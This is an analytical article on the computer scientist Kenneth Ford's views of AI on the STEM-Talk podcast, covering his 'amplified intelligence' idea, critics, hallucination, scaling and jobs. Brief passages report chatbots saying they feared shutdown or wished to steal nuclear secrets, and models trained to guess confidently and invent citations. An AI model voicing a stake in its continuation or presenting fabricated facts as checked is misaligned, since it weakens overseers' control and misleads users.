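# Kenneth Ford on artificial intelligence in the STEM-Talk podcast

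## Ford, the podcast and the record of his remarks on AI

Kenneth M. Ford (born 1955) is an American computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence since the 1980s. He co-founded a nonprofit laboratory in Pensacola, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and since 2016 he has co-hosted its podcast, STEM-Talk. Most of the show is about health, nutrition and space, but Ford also answers listeners' questions, a growing share of which concern AI. His remarks on AI run from October 2017 to October 2026. In the 2017 interview, his co-host asked him about vocal critics of AI such as Elon Musk. In 2026, he answered an hour and a half of listener questions about escaped software agents, machine consciousness and the end of humanity.

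Ford earned a doctorate in computer science at Tulane University in 1988 and started teaching at the University of West Florida the same year. In 1990 he founded IHMC on that campus with Alberto Cañas and Bruce Dunn, and he ran it until January 2025, except for a period at NASA. In January 1997 the agency asked him to set up and direct a Center of Excellence in Information Technology at its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. According to STEM-Talk's *Ken Ford talks about AI, its critics, and research at IHMC* (2017), he was also Ames's associate center director and returned to Florida in 1999. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, elected him a Fellow in 2000. Its citation, which Kernagis and Ford quote in the notes to their October 2026 episode, praises his "leadership in exploring and explaining foundational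 issues" and the large research programs he established. He later served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense.

"Foundational issues" fairly describes his own research. His books deal with how to capture what experts know in a form a program can use, and with the frame problem, the question of how a reasoning program can tell what an action leaves unchanged without checking everything in the world. He comes to today's systems from this older part of the field and from decades of running a laboratory. He has spent his career in universities, government and his own institute rather than in the companies that train the largest models. He is probably freer than their staff to doubt the companies' claims, but he is also further from the systems. IHMC works on technology that extends what people can do, and Ford has long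 described AI similarly, as a "cognitive orthosis" that amplifies a mental ability the way eyeglasses amplify sight.

### The podcast

IHMC produces STEM-Talk, whose interviews are described on its Podcast Addict page as "profiles in science". According to one episode list, the show had reached its 23rd episode by October 25, 2016. Its 200th came out on October 26, 2026. The promised schedule was one interview every other Tuesday, but the pace in 2025 and 2026 was closer to one a month. The regular hosts are Ford and Dawn Kernagis, a former IHMC colleague who now works on undersea habitats for people. Another scientist sits in when Kernagis is away or when a guest's field calls for it.

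The show has two formats. In the usual one, the hosts interview a scientist, engineer or physician for an hour or more about their career and research. Ford chairs the jokingly named "double secret selection committee", which picks the guests. The other format is a question-and-answer episode titled "Ask Me Anything". Listeners email their questions to the producer, Randy Hammer. Kernagis reads most of them out, and Ford answers most of them.

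Few of the interviews have been about AI. Kernagis and Ford summarize 30 consecutive episodes from June 2023 to June 2025, of which 28 were interviews. Twenty-three of those were about medicine, nutrition or physical performance, three were about space, one was about climate and one was about AI.

### Language models, agents and open weights

Nearly all the recent questions concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Engineers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each prediction to make the right continuation more likely. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models.

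An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or using websites, instead of only answering. A program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. Kernagis and Ford report that a long-time computer scientist described this loop in a question for the October 2026 episode and was puzzled that anyone calls it an agent. In older usage, the word meant a system that perceives an environment and acts within it in pursuit of goals. Ford knows that usage well, having published a book called *Reasoning Agents in a Dynamic World* with Patrick Hayes in 1991. The two meanings may be closer than the listener suspected, since a loop that reads a web page and then clicks on something takes in an environment and acts on it, at least in a limited sense.

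An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can't take it back, whereas users of ChatGPT or Claude can reach the model only through a company's service. Two Chinese open-weight models came up on the podcast in 2026, GLM 5.2 in August and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in September.

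### The episodes on AI

The table lists the episodes with substantial material on AI, along with interviews of guests who work in robotics. It covers only episodes 40 to 44, episode 49, and all episodes from 145 onward, so the gap between 2017 and 2022 is not evidence that Ford didn't discuss AI in those years.

| Episode | Date | Format | AI or robotics content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | August 15, 2017 | Interview | Jerry Pratt, head of IHMC's robotics group, on humanoid robots and walking on two legs |
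| 49 | October 24, 2017 | Interview | Kernagis interviews Ford on his AI research, IHMC and critics of AI |
| 145 | November 30, 2022 | Listener questions, 2 on AI | Whether a chess-playing robot or Google's chatbot LaMDA is sentient |
| 147 | January 4, 2023 | Interview | Gwen Bryan of IHMC on powered exoskeletons |
| 159 | November 6, 2023 | Listener questions, 5 on AI | How ChatGPT works, its errors, and an open letter calling for a pause |
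| 171 | August 8, 2024 | Listener questions, at least 2 on AI | Global security in the age of AI, and progress in generative AI |
| 181 | May 13, 2025 | Interview | AI researcher Ken Forbus on his Structure Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies |
| 184 | July 10, 2025 | Listener questions, 3 on AI | Transcription errors in hospitals, the future of coding, language models in medicine |
| 192 | March 5, 2026 | Listener questions, 1 on AI | Whether ChatGPT is reliable |
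| 198 | August 12, 2026 | Listener questions, all 14 on AI | Law, data centers, medicine, understanding, Chinese models, jobs |
| 199 | September 15, 2026 | Listener questions, 1 on AI | The open-weight model Kimi K3 |
| 200 | October 26, 2026 | Listener questions, all 10 on AI | Extinction, regulation, escaped agents, consciousness, fact-checking |

AI comes up on STEM-Talk far more through listeners' questions than through the choice of guests. Eight of the 56 episodes from 145 to 200 are question-and-answer episodes, and each includes at least one question on AI. The other 48 include one interview with an AI researcher, Forbus, and one with a roboticist, Bryan.

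For most of that period, AI was a minor topic on the podcast. STEM-Talk's *Ken answers questions about hypersonic flight, sentient AI, ketogenic vs Mediterranean diets* (2022), released on the same day as ChatGPT, included two questions about AI, which took up about four of its 26 minutes. One came from a listener whose friends had concluded that robots were becoming sentient because a Russian chess robot broke a boy's finger. The other was about a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming that LaMDA had feelings. A year later, AI took up roughly ten of the 39 minutes in STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn discuss chatbots, termites, kratom, ketosis* (2023). One listener asked Ford to explain how ChatGPT works, in detail but in terms a lay person could follow, and the exchange lasted under three minutes.

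The amount of AI discussion did not rise steadily after that. STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn answer listener questions on AI, grip strength, ketamine, protein* (2025) spent about seven minutes on three AI questions, which were more practical than the earlier ones. The first concerned Whisper, an OpenAI transcription tool that medical centers had started using for doctors' consultations. According to the Associated Press, it added statements that nobody had made. STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn weigh in on ChatGPT, ketamine, urolithin-A, rapamycin, and more* (2026) spent about five minutes on a single AI question, from a listener who had heard that ChatGPT sometimes denied the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk.

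In August 2026, Kernagis and Ford gave all of episode 198 to listeners' questions about AI, which the episode notes say had been "flooding our mailbox". They took 14 questions, the last of which begins almost an hour and a half in. The questions covered a much wider range than before. Listeners asked whether Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should protect AI companies, and whether courts might one day treat an AI as a legal person, as they do a corporation. They also asked about putting data centers in orbit to run on solar power, and about "distillation", the practice of training a small model from a large one. The episode drew so many more questions that Ford and Kernagis recorded another in October.

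The answers have also grown longer. The gaps between time stamps in the show notes give a rough length for each exchange, including the reading of the question. Exchanges about AI averaged about two minutes in 2022 and 2023, between six and seven in August 2026, and more than nine in October 2026, when the one on consciousness ran nearly 14. Two minutes is enough for a verdict and perhaps one reason, so if Ford's answers sound more qualified in 2026 than in 2022, some of that may just be the extra time.

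### What the record leaves out

Listeners, not Ford, set the agenda in these episodes, and they mostly write about recent news, such as an article in *The Atlantic*, a column by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, or a post by an Anthropic employee. A subject that made no headlines may never come up, however much Ford cares about it. The questions also contain listeners' premises. In August 2026, for example, Kernagis and Ford took a listener's question that stated, as reported fact, that GLM 5.2 had nearly caught up with Anthropic's Mythos model on several cybersecurity tests at about a sixth of the cost. Ford may have accepted or disputed that claim in the seven and a half minutes that followed, so the question itself is not evidence of what he believes.

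The setting is also friendly. The Webby Awards' *STEM-Talk* (2020) entry, from a year when the show was a nominee, credits Kernagis as host, Ford as co-host and Hammer as producer, and lists IHMC as the employer of all three. Ford was running IHMC at the time. Kernagis "grills" him in episode 198, according to its notes, but they consist of a list of listener questions and show no point at which she disputes an answer. She may well have pushed back on air, as notes this brief would hardly show it, but her expertise is in other areas. Between episodes 145 and 200, the show had no guest from any company that builds large language models. Ford therefore mostly encounters the case for those companies' views in a sentence or two of somebody's email, and nobody is there to defend it after he replies.

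The largest gap in the record is that the episode notes usually give the question about AI but not the answer. They are sometimes more detailed on other subjects. The notes for a March 2026 episode list five papers that Ford cited in his reply to a question about citrulline, a supplement for blood vessels, but include only the question about ChatGPT.

Oddly, the STEM-Talk notes include more of Ford's opinions when he is asking the questions. According to the notes, he said in the 2017 interview with Pratt that a humanoid robot has an advantage because people built the physical world around the human form. The notes also record that in March 2026, talking with the neuroscientist Tommy Wood, he compared studying the brain through its components to trying to understand a piece of software by examining the computer's hardware. Neither remark answered a listener's question, and the 2026 episode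 isn't about AI.

Later listener questions sometimes fill in Ford's earlier answers. In the notes to episode 184, the word "hallucinations" appears only in the listener's question about Whisper. But a listener's question from August 2026, as summarized by Kernagis and Ford, shows that Ford objected in that episode to calling a language model's errors hallucinations. Another question from the same month shows that in episode 171 he discussed a June 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which forecast how much computing power and electricity AI data centers would need. These questions are second-hand evidence, more reliable for which subjects Ford raised than for exactly what he said about them.

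The recordings contain the full answers, but only some episodes have transcripts. The podcast's pages for episodes 49, 145, 184 and 192 are marked "No transcript available." The app Metacast lists transcripts for episodes 150 to 179, including the question-and-answer episodes of 2023 and 2024. Ford's signed articles and his interviews with other outlets can substitute for some of the untranscribed answers if their dates are given, since an opinion he published in 2015 predates ChatGPT by years.

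## AI as an amplifier of human ability

Ford thinks AI should extend what people can do rather than imitate them, a view he held long before the podcast began. In an interview for Astrobiology Magazine's *The AI Problem* (2004), he said IHMC took "AI" to mean "Amplified Intelligence" and tried to fit technology to people instead of making people adapt to it. In 2015 he set out the full argument in a short editorial with three IHMC colleagues: Patrick Hayes, the philosopher Clark Glymour and the computer scientist James Allen.

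### The 2015 editorial

Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) begin *Cognitive Orthoses* by complaining that pundits and philosophers argued for decades that AI was impossible. Then, they write, within about ten years the objection became that superhuman AI was inevitable and the greatest danger humanity had ever faced. The editorial compares these reactions to the reception of vaccination, flight, splitting the atom and gene manipulation, and develops the comparison with flight.

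Would-be aviators spent a long time copying birds. They assumed that flying needed feathers and flapping, and argued about how the flapping worked. The Wright brothers also watched birds closely, but they asked about lift, stability, thrust and the physics of turning in air. Eminent scientists still called flight impossible while the brothers were demonstrating it. By the 1920s, books called for an international ban on flying machines as a danger to society.

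Ford and his co-authors say that AI made the same mistake as the inventors who copied birds' feathers and flapping. They blame the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Judging AI against human performance, they say, is like judging aircraft against birds and complaining that aircraft don't land in trees. They see the scientific goal as a computational account of mental ability in general, of which the human mind is only one example. Ford made the same point that year in a talk in Cork for the 200th anniversary of the logician George Boole's birth. In the abstract, which Simon Cocking of Irish Tech News published with an interview, he said that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. He was most interested in the reasoner formed by a person and a machine working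 together.

The practical goal is to build "cognitive orthoses". An orthosis corrects or amplifies an ability that a person already has, while a prosthesis replaces one that is missing. Eyeglasses, the standard example, extend sight but "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". An orthosis is useful only if it fits its user. Some can fit nearly everyone, because people are alike in the relevant way, and others must be fitted to the individual. Ford and colleagues see helping older people as an especially good use of the technology, since memory and abstract reasoning change with age. They also place writing and the abacus in this tradition of devices that make up for the mind's limits.

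The two terms have not been used consistently. In 2004 Ford called eyeglasses an "ocular prosthesis", and the editorial still calls the abacus a prosthesis. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, redefined both terms by the designer's intention, so that a prosthetic system is meant to replace people and an orthotic one is meant to work with them. Google Translate was prosthetic on this definition, because it finished its translation before any human editor became involved. An orthotic translator would offer options for hard passages, explain obscure references and ask for help with anything it could not resolve. Nirenburg said that no such system existed, and expected that building one would require large stores of explicit knowledge about language and the world. Today's chatbots can do most of this, and their developers achieved it mainly by training them on huge amounts of text. But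 the same chatbot will also translate a whole book with nobody checking it, so whether it is an orthosis or a prosthesis in Nirenburg's sense depends more on the user than on the machine.

The editorial ends by addressing the fear that machines will become humanity's rivals. It observes that even in fiction, the dangerous machine was often "too human" rather than too intelligent. Its example is HAL, the computer that kills most of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The editorial says HAL reflects AI's old ambition to build an artificial person, and adds that there are cheaper and more reliable ways to make people. It concludes that real computers "will (and have) already become our amplifiers and teammates".

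### The reply to Elon Musk

Kernagis asked Ford about Musk in episode 49, in October 2017, but STEM-Talk has not published a transcript of Ford's reply. Its longer notes link to the editorial, so Ford probably drew on it, but the closest available evidence comes from a few months later.

In January 2018 Ford gave lectures on AI in Ocala and Pensacola. In the recorded lecture, he argued for the name "amplified intelligence" and compared the alarm over AI with the alarm over flight. *Video of Ken Ford's lecture on AI now available* contrasts his view with that of Musk, who had urged a meeting of governors to pass AI laws before robots "start going down the street killing people" and had tweeted that AI was a greater risk than North Korea.

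Ford was blunter in a magazine interview before one of these lectures, *ai: amplifying intelligence*. The interview has no year on it, but it mentions his recent induction into the Florida Inventors Hall of Fame, which took place in late 2017. He said the claim that people should be frightened of their machines was so weak that it was "semi-humorous". He described AI as "a field, not a thing", and said its products make cars, phones and internet routers a little smarter. He added that nobody was trying to build a stand-alone reasoning machine with human traits like the ones in films.

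That last claim is hard to reconcile with what he had said less than a year before. In March 2017 he told Cardé (2017), in *Amped Up*, that AI had several camps and that some researchers were trying to build machines whose behavior was indistinguishable from a human's. DeepMind, whose program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was also openly pursuing general intelligence. It wasn't trying to build HAL, and perhaps Ford's emphasis was on "human traits". But people who worry about AI mostly worry about what a very capable machine might do, whether or not it has a human personality.

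### What the flight comparison shows

The comparison is a good argument that a machine can match a natural ability without copying the natural mechanism. It is a weaker argument against the Turing test, which ignores mechanism, so a machine could pass without working anything like a brain. The better objection to the test is that it rewards a machine for hiding what it can do. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent pauses before answering an addition problem and then gets it wrong.

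Imitation has also been more productive than the editorial suggests. Large language models, which learn by predicting human text, became the most widely used AI tools. Ford could fairly reply that they copy human writing rather than the human brain. But if machines are dangerous when they are too human, he should worry more about a program trained on billions of pages of human argument, persuasion and deceit than about a router.

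The comparison is a weak argument that AI is safe. Aircraft fly faster and higher than birds, and Ford himself drew the parallel in 2015, when he told Cocking that machine intelligence might eventually be, "in some sense", more powerful than all human intellect combined. That concedes most of the first step in the case for worrying about AI. The critics of the 1920s weren't simply foolish, either. Passenger flight did become very safe after decades of crashes, investigations and strict rules, but within a generation bombers had also burned down much of Tokyo and Dresden. Splitting the atom, which the editorial also cites as something considered impossible and then dangerous, did prove dangerous.

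The HAL example has a similar problem. In Arthur C. Clarke's telling, HAL breaks down because it has conflicting orders to report information accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. The fault is in the instructions, and a machine with no human traits could fail the same way.

Researchers inside the field were making a more careful case than Musk's at the time. Directly before the editorial, *AI Magazine* (Vol. 36 No. 4, 2015) printed an open letter under the names of Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and seven others, including DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They said that the potential benefits of AI were huge, and asked for more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. They did not call for a ban or predict a robot uprising. A longer article by Russell, Daniel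 Dewey and Max Tegmark in the same issue listed the technical problems, including how to make sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted, and how people can keep control of a system after they switch it on.

These concerns are compatible with building amplifiers, since an amplifier that misreads its user's wishes is a bad one. Ford's insistence on fit is arguably a small version of the same concern. But the editorial opens by attributing the alarm to pundits who had recently been calling AI impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the letter, because these signers had spent their careers building AI.

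Ford acknowledged that AI could do harm. He told Cocking that new technologies bring "both promise and peril", that he could imagine dystopian futures, and that "we will choose". He told Cardé that any technology can serve good or ill, but that people shouldn't feel threatened by machines because machines are products of human ingenuity. That conclusion doesn't follow, since dangerous things such as nerve gas are also products of human ingenuity. His optimism depends on people choosing well, and the comparison with flight doesn't guarantee that they will.

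### Robots as teammates

The editorial uses both "amplifier" and "teammate", but the words describe different things. An amplifier such as eyeglasses doesn't act on its own, whereas a teammate takes on part of the job, makes some decisions alone and can get them wrong. In 2004 Astrobiology Magazine asked Ford whether people would treat robots as housemates, slaves or entertainers. He answered "all and none of the above", because those were roles that people play for one another, and relationships with machines would be different. By 2015 he had adopted the word "teammate", which is also a role that people play for one another.

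Ford seems to want robots to act on their own only within limits. In 2004 he described "adjustably autonomous" robots that explore by themselves but report back when they need help or find something that meets criteria people have set. People assign the high-level tasks and leave the details to the robot. In 2017 he objected to the phrase "autonomous car" for a related reason. He told Cardé that a self-driving car physically controls itself, but a truly autonomous one might take its owner for pizza instead of a martini because it had decided he had drunk enough.

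IHMC's team came second overall, and first among the American teams, in the 2015 Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and won $1 million. Human operators directed the contest's robots from a distance. IHMC's robot was humanoid and could drive a car, get through debris and turn a valve. Ford argued to his guest Jerry Pratt that a humanlike body suits a world built for people, a sensible practical exception to his rule against imitation. The powered exoskeletons that Gwen Bryan discussed in episode 147 fit the rule better because they add to the wearer's own strength.

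The division of labor between people and machines becomes harder to maintain as the machines improve. In 2004 a planetary rover that planned its own route still needed people for nearly everything else. A software agent can now work for hours on a task that its user couldn't do and may not be able to check. The user still chooses the goal, but the term "amplification" fits less well if they can't judge the result.

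### Medicine, jobs and dependence

Listeners raised this weakness three times in 2026. No transcript of Ford's replies appears to be public, so only his earlier statements can indicate what he might have said.

In August, a listener asked about a Harvard study that the physician Peter Attia had discussed. As Kernagis and Ford summarize the listener's account, language models do extremely well on medical licensing exams and often reach the correct diagnosis, but struggle with differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms and works out how to tell them apart. If this account is right, the models are weak where an amplifier would be most useful, because a good list of alternatives helps a doctor who suspects the wrong disease more than confirmation helps one who already suspects the right one.

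Ford was enthusiastic about medical AI in 2017. He told Cardé that computers could read thousands of chapters on cancer pathways, which would take people an enormous amount of time, and draw inferences for treatments based on a patient's genetics. Such a system would amplify doctors' abilities by doing reading they don't have time for. He also described a talking avatar, a dog in a wig, that the IHMC researcher Yorick Wilks was developing to chat with Alzheimer's patients who distrusted their doctors. The avatar is more like a companion than a tool such as a pair of glasses.

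In the last question of the August episode, a listener asked whether Ford would have signed a statement by nearly 200 researchers and economists. They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time and with large-scale job losses. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to steer AI towards complementing people.

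In 2015, Ford told Cocking that new technologies typically destroy whole categories of jobs and create others. He could imagine that "jobs" as we know them would "largely disappear" while work continued in some other form. He also said that most of today's jobs hadn't existed a generation earlier, which is an exaggeration, since many common jobs, such as nursing, teaching and truck driving, are older than that. Given these views, he could accept the warning about job losses, and the call to make AI complement people is close to his own program. He might still have refused over the ten-year timetable.

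The economist Ben Jones is more optimistic about jobs. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, he argues that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that clearing them will be well-paid work. The history he draws on supports him, but none of the machines in that history could learn to clear the bottlenecks themselves.

Early employment data suggest that whether AI amplifies or replaces people matters a good deal. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied ADP payroll records for millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the economists allowed for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.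 The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and were largely absent where they use it to assist them. The study was observational, so other changes in hiring may explain part of the gap. The findings fit Ford's view that the way people use AI matters, but they also show that employers don't always choose amplification.

In October a listener worried that people who let AI write, solve problems and make decisions for them will become less capable and less fulfilled, because effort and struggle are part of a good life. Contributors to *The Essays* (Day, Jackson and colleagues) share this fear, and warn that people could become "passive passengers in our own lives". Ford, who said in 2004 that he would be lost without his computer, acknowledged a version of the worry in 2017, when he told Cardé that devices could displace human company. He wanted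 people to use them so that "we, as people, are amplified, and not diminished".

Some AI tools may leave their users less able without them than they were before. Eyeglasses are a misleading example for such tools, because a person who takes them off sees about as well as before. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study can't prove that the doctors lost skill, because the patients or the workload may also have changed, but the doctors were experienced specialists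 and the drop came quickly.

Tools can also make people perform worse while they use them. The West Virginia University newsletter *From the AI Frontier* (2026) reports a study in which AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. Accuracy was low even before the advice, so the questions were probably unusually hard, and the result may have little bearing on everyday use. The rise in confidence is still a problem for the amplifier idea, which depends on users noticing when the tool is wrong. The 2015 issue of AI Magazine that carried Ford's editorial also included an article by Daniel Russell on why people with search engines still need to learn research skills.

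## Whether language models understand, and whether they could be conscious

STEM-Talk's listeners have repeatedly asked Ford whether AI systems have minds of some kind. His published work, most of which predates chatbots, is the best guide to his view. In 1995 he, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes edited *Android Epistemology*, a collection of essays on what machines could know, believe and want. Twenty years later they wrote an editorial in which they called for a computational account of mental ability in general. Someone with these views can't dismiss machine understanding merely because a machine works differently from a brain, but can still doubt that a particular machine understands anything.

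### Claims of sentience in 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, a listener asked about a chess robot that had broken the finger of a boy in Moscow. The robot was a mechanical arm that moved the pieces, and it pinned the boy's finger when he reached for the board before it had finished its turn. The accident suggests that the robot couldn't tell a finger from a chess piece, which is, if anything, evidence that it had too little awareness of its surroundings.

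Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired, had better evidence, because LaMDA talked about itself. According to STEM-Talk's summary of the listener's question, Lemoine reported that the chatbot feared being turned off, had read *Les Misérables* and had emotions, while Google maintained that it was only responding to prompts designed for it. Google was probably right. In the conversation Lemoine published, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. When he asked what gave it joy, it mentioned time with friends and family. LaMDA had no family but was trained on text by people who did, so it would probably have produced such statements whether or not it felt anything.

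The Bing case was similar. In early 2023, Science Friday reported, Microsoft announced that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine. According to a listener's question to STEM-Talk, the new Bing chatbot soon told a reporter that it wished it were alive, and spoke of stealing nuclear secrets and making a lethal virus. The reporter, Kevin Roose, had asked it about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. A model trained on a lot of science fiction could draw on it to answer such a question.

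Ford had about a minute to say whether AI might soon have human aspirations. Even if the chatbot wanted nothing, that is reassuring only while it can only write. An agent with internet access that continues the same story might carry out part of it.

### How prediction produces a false citation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If a user asks for the capital of France, nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", because the training text overwhelmingly names Paris as the capital.

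Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a court case that supports an unusual argument. The training text contained many thousands of citations, so the model has learned their form: the names of two parties, a volume number, a page number and a year. If a famous case fits, its details get most of the probability. If none does, the probability spreads over many plausible names and then many plausible numbers, but the program still picks one each time. The result looks like a citation, but the program never checks whether the case exists. And if errors in the four parts are independent, a model that gets each part right 70% of the time will get the whole citation right only about 24% of the time.

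Red Hat's *Diagnosing and Dispelling AI Hallucinations* describes two lawyers who cited six nonexistent cases in a filing after using a language model. The model could have answered that it knew of no such case, but developers have often graded models in a way that discourages this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than a blank. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues made this argument in 2025. According to the University of Sheffield's *Artificial Unintelligence*, developers can eliminate such errors but may choose to keep them. They probably can't eliminate them all, since a model can hold back only the guesses it can recognize as guesses, but they do have a commercial reason to prefer a model that answers.

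### Whether AI was about to peak

In August 2024 a listener asked Ford about two friends, one who thought AI was about to peak and another who thought it was just getting started. According to the time stamps for STEM-Talk's *Ken and Dawn on AI, Alzheimer's, global security, keto vs low carb* (2024), Ford spent more than eight minutes on the question, far longer than on any AI question in 2022 or 2023. In the same episode he discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner's report *Situational Awareness*, and in August 2026 another listener asked him how its forecasts had held up.

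Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the growth in computing power behind the largest models, which had been about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 megawatts in 2024, one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and 100 in 2030. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 100 gigawatts is more than a fifth of American electricity production.

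The 2026 figure looks about right. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, expected several American sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026. These sites may serve customers as well as train models, so they aren't quite the same as one-gigawatt training clusters. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 are much more demanding, and a correct forecast for 2026 is only weak evidence for them.

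Orbital data centers have drawn interest because power is short on the ground. Ford spent nearly eight minutes on them in August 2026. Sunlight is plentiful in orbit, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates at most about 920 watts per square meter from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than a square kilometer of radiators, in addition to its solar panels. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the satellite would need either chips that tolerate the heat or heat pumps.

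More computing power doesn't guarantee better models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, said in May 2026 that he had predicted that "pure scaling would reach a point of diminishing returns (it did)" (quoted in Sedona.biz, 2026). He may be right about pure scaling, which means training larger models of the same kind on more text. Much of the later progress came from training models on problems with checkable answers, letting them reason at length, and giving them tools.

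Progress overall has not peaked. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. By METR's figures, it was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Although the tasks are largely software work and a 50% success rate is too low for unsupervised use, the listener's second friend was clearly right.

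### Ken Forbus's rival approach

In May 2025, Ford and his co-host James Allen, who had co-written the 2015 editorial, interviewed Ken Forbus about a very different kind of AI. In the 1980s, Forbus, Brian Falkenhainer and Dedre Gentner built the Structure Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies by comparing explicit statements.

Take the old comparison between the solar system and the atom. A person first describes each as a list of statements. The sun attracts the planet, the sun is heavier than the planet, and the planet revolves around the sun. The first two facts together cause the third. The sun is also yellow. In the atom, the nucleus attracts the electron, the nucleus is heavier than the electron, and the electron revolves around the nucleus. The program then goes through four steps:

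1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "attracts" with "attracts". These pairs suggest that the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron.
2. It rejects inconsistent combinations. The sun can't correspond to the nucleus in one statement and the electron in another.
3. It scores what remains and prefers a connected system of relations to isolated similarities. If a diagram showed the electron in yellow, that resemblance to the sun would count for little.
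4. It carries over what is missing. The description of the atom has no statement about causes, so the program proposes that attraction and the difference in mass make the electron revolve.

This last step is also a guess, and a poor one as physics, because electrons don't orbit like planets. But anyone can list the matches that led to it and see where the analogy fails. There is no comparably simple record of why a language model produced a citation.

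But somebody has to write the statements the program uses. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that finding an analogy is mostly a matter of choosing the right description, and that the program leaves this part to people. I think they had a point. Language models can find analogies in ordinary prose without anyone preparing statements first, which is a large part of why they became so widely used.

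### "Hallucination" and fact-checking

Ford objected to the word "hallucination" in July 2025 and discussed his objection for about eight minutes in August 2026, after a listener asked him to expand on it. The notes to both episodes leave out his reasons, but the usual one is that a hallucination is a failure of perception, and a model that invents a court case hasn't misperceived anything. The notes to the October 2026 episode use "confabulation" instead. In neurology, that word describes patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented stories, without intending to deceive anyone. The word fits models better because the same process produces their true and false statements.

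The question that prompted Ford's objection to "hallucination" mentioned Whisper, the tool that the word fits best. Whisper sometimes transcribes words during a pause in which nobody spoke, which is in a sense hearing things that aren't there. Your Brain Explained describes its interview with Ford, *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It*, as explaining why AI products "might be lying to us". The wording is the show's, and "lying" is a worse term than "hallucination" for these errors, since a lie requires an intention to deceive.

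Joe Slater, who co-wrote "ChatGPT Is Bullshit", prefers the word "bullshit", which philosophers use for talk that is indifferent to truth. Slater (2023) warns in *Truth, Verification and LLMs* that a language model is not a source for truth because it doesn't verify anything against the real world. This warning applies less to chatbots that search the web before they answer.

Searching would also have helped with the Charlie Kirk question, which STEM-Talk included in March 2026. Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, so a model whose training text ended before then was likely to treat news of his death as false unless it searched. The model was out of date, which is easier to fix than fabrication.

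In *From rogue AI agents to factchecking AI*, Kernagis and Ford summarize a general remedy that a listener proposed in October 2026, which is to have a separate AI agent confirm in a database that each asserted fact exists. This works well for citations. A program can look up the volume and page in a legal database, and it would have caught all six of the lawyers' cases. But it wouldn't catch a real case that the model misdescribes. Somebody has to read the judgment for that, and a second language model can misread it too. The remedy also doesn't help with the many other claims that aren't in any database.

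The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the first model makes 100 false statements and the checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 20 survive. If the two models learned from similar text and share half of the errors, the checker misses those 50 and ten of the others, so 60 survive. That is fewer than 100, but a user who believes the answer has been checked may trust it more than they should.

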